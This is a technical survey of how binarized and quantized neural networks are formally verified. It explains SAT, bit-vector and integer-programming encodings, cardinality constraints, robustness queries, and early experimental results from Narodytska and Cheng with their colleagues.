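# SAT-based and bit-precise verification of binarized and quantized neural networks

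## What binarized and quantized networks compute, and what it means to verify them

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another list, such as a score for each class the image might belong to. Training sets its parameters, usually in 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. To save memory and energy, engineers often use far fewer bits per number when they run the trained network on a phone, a car computer or a server. In a binarized network, most weights and activations take only two values, such as −1 and 1. A quantized network computes with integers of a few bits, typically 4 to 8, and rounds and clamps the results after each layer.

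Verifying a network means proving that it has some property on every input in a given set, whereas testing checks only the inputs that someone tried. For low-bit networks, the proof can apply to the exact computation that the device performs. Inputs, weights and intermediate results are all finite strings of bits, so a question about the network can be expressed in propositional logic, the logic of fixed-width machine integers, or integer programming, all of which have general-purpose solvers.

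### Neurons, layers and the binarized block

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative sums by zero:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and its outputs are the next layer's inputs. Convolutional layers, the usual kind for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Each is still a linear map followed by an activation function.

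Binarized networks in their present form date from 2016, when Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, trained networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1 at run time. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a network as a chain of blocks. Each block takes a vector x of −1s and 1s and performs three steps:

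- Linear step: y = Ax + b, where every entry of the matrix A is −1 or 1.
- Batch normalization: zᵢ = αᵢ(yᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ + γᵢ. This rescaling makes training more stable. After training, all four constants are fixed.
- Sign: the output is 1 if zᵢ ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise.

The last block has a linear step and then picks the class with the largest score. The network can easily handle images with 8-bit pixels instead of −1s and 1s, because the first layer can process each bit separately and add up the results with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on to 128.

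The block computes a Boolean function, even though its biases and batch normalization constants are real numbers. In an example from Narodytska and colleagues, a neuron has two inputs with weights 1 and −1, bias −0.5, and constants α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. For the inputs (−1, 1), the linear step gives −2.5 and normalization gives −0.044, so the output is −1. The other three possible inputs all give a positive normalized value and the output 1, so a truth table with four rows fully describes the neuron. In general, a binarized neuron counts how many inputs agree with its weights and compares the count with a threshold. The first translations into clauses used this fact.

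Binarized networks were designed to run on small devices, not to make verification easier. Courbariaux and colleagues cite estimates that a 32-bit floating-point multiplication uses about 3.7 picojoules on an older chip process, while fetching 64 bits from main memory uses 1,300 to 2,600. One-bit weights need a thirty-second of the memory of 32-bit ones. They also remove the need for multiplication. The product of two ±1 values is 1 exactly when they are equal, which a logic gate called XNOR can compute, and the neuron's sum becomes a count of ones. On reprogrammable chips, a floating-point multiplier takes up about 200 units of circuitry and an XNOR gate takes one. Accuracy held up well on small benchmarks. Binarized networks had an error rate of 0.96% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, against 0.94% for a conventional network, and 10.15% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, against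 7.62% for the best conventional network in the comparison.

Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016) had the same motive for *XNOR-Net*. AlexNet, then a standard image classifier, needed 249 megabytes of memory and 1.5 billion high-precision operations per image, too much for phones of the time. Their method replaces a group of real weights W with αB, where B holds the signs of the weights and α is the average of their absolute values. With binary weights and ordinary activations, AlexNet kept its accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. However, the scale factors put real numbers back into the computation, and a verifier has to handle them.

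### The arithmetic of a quantized layer

Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017) observed in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* that one-bit networks often lose substantial accuracy. They proposed using 8-bit integers instead, and Google's TensorFlow Lite software adopted their scheme. In this scheme, an integer q represents the real number r = S(q − Z), where the scale S is a positive real number and the zero-point Z is the integer that represents 0.

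A layer in this scheme multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations and adds the products in a 32-bit accumulator without rounding. To return to 8 bits, the layer multiplies the sum by a constant that combines the scales of the weights, inputs and outputs. This constant is not an integer, so the software represents it as a fixed-point number followed by a right shift. It then rounds the result to the nearest integer and clamps it to the range 0 to 255. This clamp often makes a separate activation function unnecessary.

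Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, use a leaner version that keeps what matters for verification. Each neuron has a shift k and an output width of N bits, and computes

x′ = Σ wⱼxⱼ + b

x″ = ⌊x′ · 2^(−k)⌋

y = max(0, min(2^N − 1, x″))

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. In binary, the middle step just deletes the last k bits.

Take a neuron with weights (3, −2), bias 1, k = 2 and N = 2, so that the output runs from 0 to 3. The inputs (5, 4) give x′ = 15 − 8 + 1 = 8, and 8/4 = 2.0. The inputs (5, 3) give x′ = 10, and 10/4 = 2.5. The integer neuron returns 2 for both, although the outputs differ over the reals. Clamping can cause a larger error than rounding. The inputs (7, 0) give 22/4 = 5.5 over the reals, but the integer neuron returns 3.

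The output of such a neuron is a step function of x′, and the number of steps doubles with each additional output bit. Henzinger and colleagues say this is why the linear-programming methods that work well on ReLU networks become extremely inefficient on quantized ones.

One trained network can thus be interpreted as a real-valued model, a 32-bit floating-point program or an 8-bit integer program, and a proof about one does not necessarily hold for the others. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, point out that verifiers for real-valued networks do not soundly model floating-point arithmetic, and that this mismatch has allowed researchers to construct misclassified inputs for networks that an exact verifier had declared robust. The mismatch is larger when the arithmetic uses only a few bits, and experiments from 2020 found that some verdicts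 change with the number of bits.

Even "the 8-bit program" can be ambiguous. In the example neuron, rounding 2.5 to the nearest integer with halves going up would give 3, whereas rounding down gives 2, so the rounding rule is part of the network's definition, as the weights are. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran the same 8-bit image classifier, from the same file with the same scales, on several processors, using one device of each kind. Two processors that shared their integer routines agreed on all 1,000 test images. Pairs with different routines agreed on 958 to 965, although the floating-point version agreed on all 1,000 for every pair measured. The integer sums are exact on every processor, and the routines differ in the rescaling and rounding that follow. The changed predictions roughly cancel out, so an accuracy figure does not reveal them.

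Shin tried to remedy this on one pair of processors by making every scale a power of two, which should reduce the rescaling to a pure shift, as in the three formulas above. Agreement instead fell from 958 to 919 or 869, depending on how the scales were rounded, because the software did not treat the power of two as an exact shift and the coarser scales magnified the differences. A bit-precise proof therefore holds only for a network together with one rounding routine, and it may no longer hold when the file is copied to another chip.

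### How common low-bit arithmetic is now

Shin calls 8-bit integers the default recipe for edge deployment, meaning networks that run in cameras, phones and vehicles instead of data centres. Henzinger and colleagues mention that Tesla designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 for 8-bit networks. Some devices use fewer bits. *FraQAT* (2025) reports an image generator with 600 million parameters running on a Samsung phone's integer accelerator with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, except for 16-bit activations in the last layer.

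Large language models have since moved the same way. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Among the most popular models, quantized ones accounted for 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. The count excludes closed commercial models. The economic reason for the shift is that lower precision lets the same hardware do more work. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *QATFactory* that the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 processor doubles from 16 to 8 bits and again from 8 to 4. On an older Nvidia card, the Tesla T4, *Are Large Language Models Economically Viable for Industry Deployment?* (2026) measured nearly twice the throughput at 4 bits, with 57% to 61% less energy per request.

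However, much of this 4-bit arithmetic is not integer arithmetic. In the standard format MXFP4, a weight is one of fifteen values (0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6) times a power of two shared by a block of 32 weights. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (Kang, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) proves that a row of such weights equals a row of 8-bit integers times a single power of two if the blocks' exponents differ by at most three. Doubling the fifteen values makes them integers of magnitude at most 12, and the difference in exponents multiplies them by at most 8, so no integer in the row exceeds 96 in magnitude, which fits in 8 bits. Between 97.9% and 99.97% of rows in seven language models meet this condition. With 8-bit activations, the matrix multiplications in those rows are exact integer sums.

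Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026), in *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, observe that a language model's non-linear layers and embedding tables usually stay at higher precision because they are sensitive to rounding. A bit-precise encoding of a complete language model would therefore also have to include floating-point operations. The integer formulas describe image classifiers and controllers on small devices much more closely than they describe language models. Henzinger and colleagues judged that fully binarized networks, which have the oldest verification methods, were "not very common in practice".

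### Queries, robustness, soundness and completeness

A verification query is a question of the form "Is there an input satisfying A whose output satisfies B?", where A defines a region of inputs and B describes a faulty output. If the answer is yes, the solver returns such an input as a counterexample. If the answer is no, the property holds for every input in the region. Engineers more often write the requirement as "every input in A has an acceptable output", in which case B is the negation of "acceptable".

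For the two-input neuron, let A be "x₁ = 5 and x₂ is 3 or 4" and B be "the output exceeds 2". No input satisfying A makes the integer neuron satisfy B, but in the real-valued model (5, 3) does, because it gives 2.5. The real-valued model can also make the dangerous error of missing a fault. If the input is fixed at (5, 3) and B is changed to "the output is below 2.5", the integer neuron has a fault and the real-valued model does not.

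Most of the literature is about one kind of query, local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x if no allowed small change to x changes the predicted class. Usually, each pixel may change independently by at most ε. Narodytska and colleagues define robustness against the true label instead of the predicted class, which is equivalent when the network classifies x correctly. As a query, A contains all images within ε of x, and B is true when the network predicts a different class.

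Checking every perturbed image individually is infeasible even for small images. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and if each can go up one grey level, go down one or stay the same, there are up to 3^784 images to check, about 10^374. A robustness proof covers all of these images but doesn't apply to other digits, so researchers repeat the query for many test images. They report verifiable accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. The same form of query can check other properties, such as whether any input makes a network and its compressed copy give different answers.

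A verifier is sound if it never approves a network that violates the property, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Jia and Rinard call verification exact when it is both. Many faster methods give up completeness. They compute a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but may be wider than necessary. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and a network computes x − x. The output is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges subtracts one range from the other and gets a range from −1 to 1. The method is sound, but it cannot confirm that the output stays below 0.5. Exact verification is slow. Jia and Rinard mention an exact verifier that needs hundreds of seconds for a real-valued network that runs in a few milliseconds. A verifier can also be sound for the real-valued model but unsound for the integer program, as the example neuron showed.

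### What the solvers do

A SAT solver works on formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). Such a formula is an AND of clauses, and each clause is an OR of literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The solver either finds truth values that make every clause true or establishes that none exist. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on all formulas, but modern solvers cope with many very large industrial ones. They combine three operations, which four clauses are enough to show:

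(¬a ∨ b), (¬a ∨ c), (¬b ∨ ¬c), (a ∨ b ∨ d)

The solver begins by branching, which means picking a variable and trying a value for it, say d = true and then a = true. It then uses unit propagation to find the values that these choices force. Since ¬a is false, the first clause requires b to be true, and the second clause then requires c to be true. This makes the third clause false, which is a conflict. In clause learning, the solver traces the conflict back to the choices that caused it. Here a = true causes the conflict whatever the value of d, so the solver adds the clause (¬a) and never tries a = true again. It then finds a solution with a and b false and d true. If the formula also contained the clause (a), the learned clause (¬a) would contradict it, showing that no solution exists. On a formula that describes a network, one learned clause can rule out an enormous number of inputs at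 once.

Arithmetic is awkward to express in clauses. SMT solvers accept formulas that combine logic with a theory, and the natural theory for quantized networks is that of bit-vectors, whose variables are fixed-width machine integers. For example, no ordinary integer satisfies x + 1 < x, but the unsigned 4-bit integer x = 15 does, because 15 + 1 wraps around to 0, as it would on a chip.

The standard way to decide such formulas is bit-blasting, which replaces each arithmetic operation with a circuit of logic gates and each gate with clauses. Adding two bits p and q produces a sum bit s and a carry bit c. Four clauses define the sum, (p ∨ q ∨ ¬s), (p ∨ ¬q ∨ s), (¬p ∨ q ∨ s) and (¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬s), and three define the carry, (¬c ∨ p), (¬c ∨ q) and (c ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬q). Longer additions chain these circuits together, and multiplication by 3 is one shift and one addition. Rounding down needs no gates because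 it only deletes bits. In the example neuron, x′ = 10 is 1010 in binary, and deleting the last two bits leaves binary 10, which is 2. The sums make the formula large, since a neuron with hundreds of inputs needs a long chain of adders.

Integer linear programming (ILP) uses linear inequalities as constraints and requires all variables to be integers, while mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) requires this of only some. For an integer x′, the rounding step y = ⌊x′/4⌋ is equivalent to 4y ≤ x′ ≤ 4y + 3 with y an integer. If x′ = 10, the inequalities require y to be between 1.75 and 2.5, so y = 2.

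The solver's main tool is the linear relaxation, which is the same problem without the integer requirement and is much easier to solve. Here the relaxation allows every y from 1.75 to 2.5, which rules out y = 3 without any search. Now suppose the next layer doubles y, and the query is whether the result can reach 5. The relaxation allows this at y = 2.5, so it cannot answer the query. The solver then branches into y ≤ 2, where the doubled value is at most 4, and y ≥ 3, which contradicts 4y ≤ 10. Neither branch can reach 5, so the answer is no. The relaxation by itself is sound but incomplete. Branching restores completeness, but the search can grow exponentially.

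For binarized networks, these approaches are direct alternatives, because a neuron that compares a count with a threshold can be encoded equally well as clauses or as linear inequalities. Narodytska and colleagues began with a mixed-integer formulation, removed its real-valued variables to obtain a pure integer program, and then converted that into clauses. The clausal version was the fastest of the three to solve.

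## 2017–2018: The first exact translations of binarized networks into propositional logic

In September 2017, Narodytska and colleagues posted the first exact translation of a deep neural network into a Boolean formula. About three weeks later, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, posted another that they had developed independently. In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017), they treated the network as hardware and applied the tools engineers use to check circuits.

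A translation is exact if the formula's solutions are precisely the network's valid input-output pairs. Earlier exact methods worked on real-valued networks and could handle only small ones. Narodytska and colleagues mention a method that handled 300 ReLU neurons and seven inputs, whereas an MNIST image has 784 input pixels.

### From real constants to one integer threshold

Narodytska and colleagues started with a mixed-integer program that follows the binarized block step by step. It has a real variable yᵢ for each neuron's weighted sum, a real variable zᵢ for the normalized value and a two-valued variable vᵢ for the output. The linear step and batch normalization are already linear equations. The sign function is not linear. The standard trick is to choose a constant M larger than any possible |z| and, writing the output as 0 or 1, to require

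z ≥ −M(1 − v) and z < Mv

If v = 1, these inequalities require z ≥ 0, and if v = 0, they require z < 0.

The real variables turn out to be unnecessary. Narodytska (2018), in *Formal Analysis of Deep Binarized Neural Networks*, describes the key insight as treating the block as one function instead of encoding each of its layers separately. Both y and z depend only on the inputs x, so one can substitute them away. The output is 1 exactly when

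α(⟨a, x⟩ + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0

where ⟨a, x⟩ stands for the sum a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. The constant σ is positive. If α is positive too, this is the same as

⟨a, x⟩ ≥ μ − b − σγ/α

The left side is an integer because all weights and inputs are −1 or 1. The right side is a fixed real number, and rounding it up to an integer C does not change the neuron's output, because an integer is at least t exactly when it is at least t rounded up. In the two-input neuron from the previous section, with weights 1 and −1, the right side is −0.1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.1/0.12, or about −1.27. So C = −1, and the neuron outputs 1 exactly when x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.

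If α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the output is 1 when the sum is at most the right side rounded down. Narodytska and colleagues round down in this case but print the inequality in its original direction. Jia and Rinard give the correct form. If α is 0, the output is constant and depends only on the sign of γ.

The rounding is exact for batch normalization over the real numbers. A device that computes the normalization in floating point could get the wrong sign when z is extremely close to 0. Storing the integer C on the device and comparing the sum with it avoids this problem and takes less computation.

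### From the threshold to a count of literals

The next step is to replace −1 and 1 by false and true. If t of the n inputs have the same sign as their weights, each of these contributes 1 to the sum and each of the others −1, so the sum is 2t − n. It reaches C exactly when t is at least (n + C)/2, which we can again round up to an integer D.

An input with weight 1 agrees with its weight when it is true, and an input with weight −1 agrees when it is false. The literal lⱼ is therefore xⱼ for a positive weight and ¬xⱼ for a negative one, and the whole neuron becomes

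v ⇔ (l₁ + … + lₙ ≥ D)

The condition in brackets is a cardinality constraint, which requires at least D of the given literals to be true. The neuron is a *reified* cardinality constraint because a variable, v, represents the condition's truth value. The next layer takes v as an input.

For the two-input neuron, n = 2 and C = −1, so D is 0.5 rounded up, which is 1. The literals are x₁ and ¬x₂, and at least one of them has to be true:

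v ⇔ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)

As clauses, this is (¬v ∨ x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), (v ∨ ¬x₁) and (v ∨ x₂). The output is false only when x₁ is false and x₂ is true, the one case where the original arithmetic gave −1. The clauses contain none of the five real constants. The sum x₁ − x₂ can only be −2, 0 or 2, so any constants that put the real threshold above −2 and no higher than 0 produce the same three clauses.

Cheng and colleagues reached the same kind of condition from circuit design, using XNOR gates, a counter and a comparator that checks whether at least half the inputs match their weights. Their network model is narrower because it has no batch normalization and treats the bias as an extra input fixed at 1. In their example, a neuron has five inputs, including the bias, and three match their weights. The threshold is half of five, rounded up to three, so the neuron outputs 1.

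### Counting with clauses

The cardinality constraints still have to become clauses. If at least D of n literals are true, every group of n − D + 1 literals must contain a true one, so the direct encoding has one clause for each such group. With 100 inputs and D = 50, that takes about 10²⁹ clauses.

Narodytska and colleagues instead used the sequential counter, which Sinz, in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints*, had introduced in 2005. It goes through the literals one at a time and keeps a running count in unary. An auxiliary variable r(i, j) is true exactly when at least j of the first i literals are true. Three rules define these variables:

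- r(1, 1) ⇔ l₁, and r(1, j) is false for every j from 2 to D.
- r(i, 1) ⇔ lᵢ ∨ r(i−1, 1) for every i from 2 to n.
- r(i, j) ⇔ (lᵢ ∧ r(i−1, j−1)) ∨ r(i−1, j) for i from 2 to n and j from 2 to D.

According to the last rule, at least j of the first i literals are true if at least j of the first i − 1 are true, or if at least j − 1 of those are true and literal i is also true. The variable r(n, D) is then the truth value of the whole constraint, and two more clauses make it equal to the neuron's output v.

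A neuron with weights (1, −1, −1, 1) and C = 0 has D = 2. For the input (1, 1, −1, −1), its counter fills in as follows.

| i | Literal lᵢ | Value | r(i, 1) | r(i, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | true | true | false |
| 2 | ¬x₂ | false | true | false |
| 3 | ¬x₃ | true | true | true |
| 4 | x₄ | false | true | true |

The bottom right entry is true, so the neuron outputs 1. The original arithmetic gives the same output, since 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, which meets the threshold.

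The third rule takes four clauses for each pair (i, j):

(¬lᵢ ∨ ¬r(i−1, j−1) ∨ r(i, j)), (¬r(i−1, j) ∨ r(i, j)),

(¬r(i, j) ∨ lᵢ ∨ r(i−1, j)), (¬r(i, j) ∨ r(i−1, j−1) ∨ r(i−1, j))

The first rule takes D + 1 clauses in total, and the second takes three for each i. A neuron therefore needs nD auxiliary variables and (n − 1)(4D − 1) + D + 3 clauses, including the two for the output. The small neuron above needs 8 variables and 26 clauses.

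The first two of the four clauses make r(i, j) true when the count is high enough, and the other two make it false when the count is too low. Sinz needed only the first pair, because Sinz's encoding only requires that at most k variables be true. A neuron needs both pairs, because without the second the solver could set v to true even when too few inputs agree with their weights. In the first version of their paper, Narodytska and colleagues printed Sinz's one-sided clauses, including one that forbids the count from exceeding the threshold. Taken literally, that clause excludes every input for which a neuron's count exceeds its threshold, so a solver could declare a faulty network safe. The later version has the equivalences given above. The tables of results are identical in both versions, which suggests that the mistake was in the text and not in the program.

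The counter becomes very big for large neurons, needing 307,328 auxiliary variables and about 1.2 million clauses for one neuron with 784 inputs and D = 392. Sinz also described a much smaller encoding that adds up the inputs in binary. For an upper limit of 392 out of 784, it takes at most 5,455 clauses, whereas the sequential counter takes 614,263. However, with the binary encoding, the solver may have to search before it detects that an assignment breaks the limit. With the sequential counter, unit propagation is enough, because it sets all the other variables to false as soon as k are true.

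Researchers are still looking for smaller encodings. Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux express "at most one of n" with slightly more than 2n clauses in *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints*, while the sequential counter needs 3n − 4. Size remains a problem for binarized networks, though. Yang, Tan and colleagues note in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) that a few hundred neurons can easily lead to millions of variables and clauses. Solvers developed since 2020 avoid these clauses by handling each count directly.

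### The choice of the largest score

The formula must also encode which class has the largest score. For each pair of classes i and j, with scores wᵢ and wⱼ, Narodytska and colleagues introduce a variable dᵢⱼ that is true exactly when wᵢ ≥ wⱼ. The network predicts class i if dᵢⱼ is true for every j.

Comparing the scores of two classes is also a counting problem. Subtracting the weights of class j from those of class i gives 0 where they agree and 2 or −2 where they differ. Inputs with equal weights for both classes therefore cancel, and the comparison becomes a reified cardinality constraint on the remaining inputs.

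In Narodytska and colleagues' example, the scores are w₁ = x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 and w₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + 0.2. The network predicts class 1 when 2x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 0.7, or x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.35, where the right side rounds up to C = 1. With n = 2, the bound D is 1.5 rounded up to 2, so both literals must be true. This gives d₁₂ ⇔ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂), and the network predicts class 1 only for the input (1, −1).

The encoding assumes that no two scores are equal. If ties can occur, a bit-precise formula must also include the deployed network's tie-breaking rule.

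### Robustness and equivalence as formulas

To check local robustness at an image x, Narodytska and colleagues add an integer variable τᵢ for the change to each pixel and join four conditions by AND:

- Every τᵢ lies between −ε and ε.
- Every changed pixel xᵢ + τᵢ is still a valid pixel value.
- The network formula holds for the input x + τ and the output o.
- The output o differs from the correct label.

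Any solution to the formula gives a misclassified image x + τ. The formula can omit comparisons between incorrect classes, because the network makes an error if any class scores higher than the correct one. For ten digits, this leaves nine comparisons.

The encoding also covers a stronger attack, in which a single pattern of changes τ must work on many images. The formula then contains a copy of the network for each image, all with the same τ, and a cardinality constraint requires at least a given share of the copies to make an error. The formula grows in proportion to the number of images.

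Two networks are equivalent if they give the same output for every valid input. To check this, an engineer combines their formulas, gives them the same input variables and requires their outputs to differ. Engineers can use this check to compare a network with its compressed copy, or to find out whether the order in which software blurs and rotates an image affects the network's output.

Suppose, for example, that someone removes the two-input neuron's batch normalization to save time. The neuron then outputs 1 when x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5, so its formula changes from x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ to x₁ ∧ ¬x₂. The solver returns the input where both values are 1 as a witness that the two neurons differ. If someone instead keeps the normalization and changes the bias from −0.5 to 0, C is still −1, so the formula stays the same and the neurons are equivalent.

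Because the formula constrains inputs and outputs together, a solver can also fix the output and search for an input that produces it. *Formal Analysis of Deep Binarized Neural Networks* describes how this was applied to porous materials. A three-layer binarized network predicts a material's physical properties from a black-and-white image of its structure. Integer programming and SMT solvers generated 16 × 16 pixel images with the requested properties. Such a search needs additional constraints on the image, or the solver tends to return noise.

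### A search that splits the network in two

The network formula is a chain of blocks, and neighbouring blocks share only the variables that carry activations from one to the next. Narodytska and colleagues use this to divide the search. One part of the formula, the generator, contains the permitted pixel changes and the first block. The other part, the verifier, contains the remaining blocks and the requirement that the label be wrong. They have only the outputs y of the first block in common. The search then repeats the following steps:

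1. Find a permitted change and the resulting activations ŷ that satisfy the generator. If there are none, the network is robust on this image.
2. Fix y = ŷ and run the solver on the verifier. If it finds a solution, the change is a genuine counterexample.
3. Otherwise, extract from the solver a subset of the values in ŷ that already rules out an error. Add a clause to the generator that forbids this combination, and return to step 1.

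The search always ends because each failed round removes at least one of finitely many patterns ŷ. It can be quick because a small subset often removes many patterns at once.

Suppose the first block has three outputs and the rest of the network makes an error only when y₁ is true and y₂ is false. The generator first proposes (false, true, true). The verifier finds no solution, and y₁ = false alone is enough to rule one out, so the search adds the clause (y₁). The generator next proposes (true, true, false), which fails because y₂ is true, so the search adds (¬y₂). These two clauses exclude six of the eight patterns. If no permitted change to the input produces either of the other two, the generator has no solution left, which proves robustness. In a block with 200 outputs, a clause that involves only 12 of them excludes 2¹⁸⁸ patterns.

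### What the 2017 experiments could verify

Narodytska and colleagues tested the method on the ordinary MNIST digits, a version with rotated digits, and a version with parts of photographs as the background. Their networks were fully connected, with a first layer of 200 neurons, three layers of 100 and an output layer. Accuracy was 95.7% on the ordinary digits, 71% on the rotated ones and 70% on those with photographic backgrounds.

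Two additional layers at the start of these networks reduced each pixel from a grey level to a single bit, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and made the search space smaller. A change of one grey level therefore had an effect only if it moved a pixel across its cut-off. The experiments did not test pixels with several bits. Jia and Rinard later argued that binarizing the input discards information that a coarser set of grey levels would keep.

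For each dataset, the experiment used 200 correctly classified images, 20 per digit, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 1, 3 or 5 grey levels. The solver had 300 seconds per query. It first tried to change only the half of the pixels that most influence the prediction, and considered all pixels if that failed. The experiment compared three methods: solving the clauses with the SAT solver Glucose, solving the integer program with SCIP, and running the split search on the same clauses. The table shows how many of the 200 queries each method solved.

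| Dataset | ε | SAT | ILP | Split search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 180 | 130 | 171 |
| MNIST | 3 | 187 | 148 | 181 |
| MNIST | 5 | 191 | 165 | 188 |
| Rotated | 1 | 179 | 125 | 197 |
| Rotated | 3 | 193 | 155 | 198 |
| Rotated | 5 | 196 | 170 | 198 |
| Photographic background | 1 | 191 | 143 | 191 |
| Photographic background | 3 | 107 | 67 | 119 |
| Photographic background | 5 | 104 | 70 | 116 |

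Of the 1,800 queries, plain SAT solved 85%, integer programming 65% and the split search 87%. The split search was clearly faster than plain SAT on rotated digits, averaging about 14 seconds compared with about 60. Integer programming averaged 9 to 11 seconds on that dataset, but only over the queries it solved, which were probably the easier ones.

Most solved queries produced a counterexample rather than a proof of robustness, which is why the number of solved queries for ordinary and rotated digits rises with ε, although larger regions are harder to prove safe. Narodytska and colleagues report proofs separately for the digits with photographic backgrounds. At ε = 1, both clausal methods proved robustness for 138 of the 200 images. At ε = 3, the split search proved it for 21. At ε = 5, the split search proved robustness for only 4 images, found counterexamples for 112 and left 84 undecided.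 The experiment showed that exact answers were possible for networks of this size, but that these networks were rarely robust to changes of even a few grey levels out of 256.

The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had about 3 million variables and 12 million clauses. Two hundred first-layer counters, each with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392, would require far more, at 61 million variables. Narodytska and colleagues note that the size depends on the thresholds and the pixel values. The formulas are probably smaller because many binarized pixels cannot flip when the permitted change is small, so they enter the counters as constants.

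### Circuits that share their sums

Cheng and colleagues try to shrink the formula differently. They turn each neuron into a circuit module and wire the modules together like the network. Another module checks whether the inputs and outputs have the undesired property. The result is a miter, which in hardware design is a circuit with a single output that should always be 0. The standard design tools Yosys and ABC convert the miter into clauses, and the SAT solver CryptoMiniSat searches for an input that makes the output 1.

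This was not enough for networks with thousands of inputs and neurons, so Cheng and colleagues looked for redundant computation within a layer. Because weights take only two values, two neurons in a layer often have identical weights for many inputs, which would be rare with real-valued weights. Their counts over those inputs are equal, so one circuit can compute the count for both.

If a set of neurons I has identical weights on a set of inputs J, sharing saves (|I| − 1) · |J| counting steps. Cheng and colleagues call such a pair of sets a factoring. One of their examples has three neurons and six inputs, where 0 stands for the weight −1:

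| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons 2 and 3 agree on inputs 1, 3, 4 and 5, which saves four steps. Neurons 1 and 2 agree on inputs 0, 2 and 3, but neuron 2's count for input 3 already comes from the group it shares with neuron 3. So the second group can contain only inputs 0 and 2, which saves two more steps. Together, the two groups reduce 18 steps to 12.

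Cheng and colleagues prove that finding even the single best group is NP-hard. Their proof starts from a known NP-hard problem about two sets of points with links between them. The task is to choose a subset of each set so that every point in one subset is linked to every point in the other, with as many links as possible. A group of neurons that agree on a group of inputs has the same structure. They also prove that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of SAT, no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the best saving. Their tool therefore uses a greedy procedure, which goes through the neurons in order and takes the best group it can find for each. In the small example, it would first take neurons 1 and 2 on inputs 0, 2 and 3, and then neurons 2 and 3 on inputs 1, 4 and 5. This also saves six steps, but in general the procedure comes with no guarantee.

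Cheng and colleagues show that the verification problem is NP-complete by turning each clause of a SAT problem into one neuron. For the clause (x₃ ∨ ¬x₅ ∨ x₆), the neuron computes −x₃ + x₅ − x₆ − 2. This is 1 if all three literals are false and at most −1 otherwise, so the neuron outputs −1 exactly when the clause is true. All neurons can therefore output −1 at once if and only if the SAT problem has a solution. This reduction needs only a single layer, so sharing sums can make typical queries faster but cannot remove the worst case.

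The queries in their experiments test whether any possible input can make the network assign high scores to two classes at once, such as "stop" and "priority road". Local robustness, by contrast, concerns only inputs near a given image. The networks had three hidden layers and classified MNIST digits, with one bit per pixel, or German traffic signs, with three bits per pixel. Each query had a 90-minute limit on an 18-core machine. The table shows selected results.

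| Network | Both scores at least | Answer | Time, separate sums | Time, shared sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 100 neurons | 30% | possible | 2 min 20 s | 57 s |
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 60% | possible | over 90 min | 10 min 50 s |
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 90% | impossible | 2 min 5 s | 1 min |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 40% | possible | 10 min 48 s | 4 min 19 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 60% | unknown | over 90 min | over 90 min |
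| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 95% | impossible | 31 min 25 s | 41 min 9 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 1,000 | 40% | possible | out of memory | 9 min 35 s |

Sharing at least halved the time in most cases and made the largest network tractable, although it slowed down one of the two proofs. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the undecided query was hard because 60% lies near the point where the answer changes from "possible" to "impossible".

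The results for the largest network are weaker than its size suggests. In the paper, a class's score is the number of last-layer activations that match that class's weights, and a random pattern would match about half of them. All four queries on that network required scores between 12% and 40%, which are easy to reach, and each time the solver found an input instead of proving that none exists. The queries did not require these inputs to look like traffic signs.

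The two proofs of impossibility may also depend only on the network's last layer. Two classes can both reach 90 out of 100 only if their weights agree in at least 80 places. If they agree in fewer, the two classes cannot both score that high, whatever the earlier layers compute.

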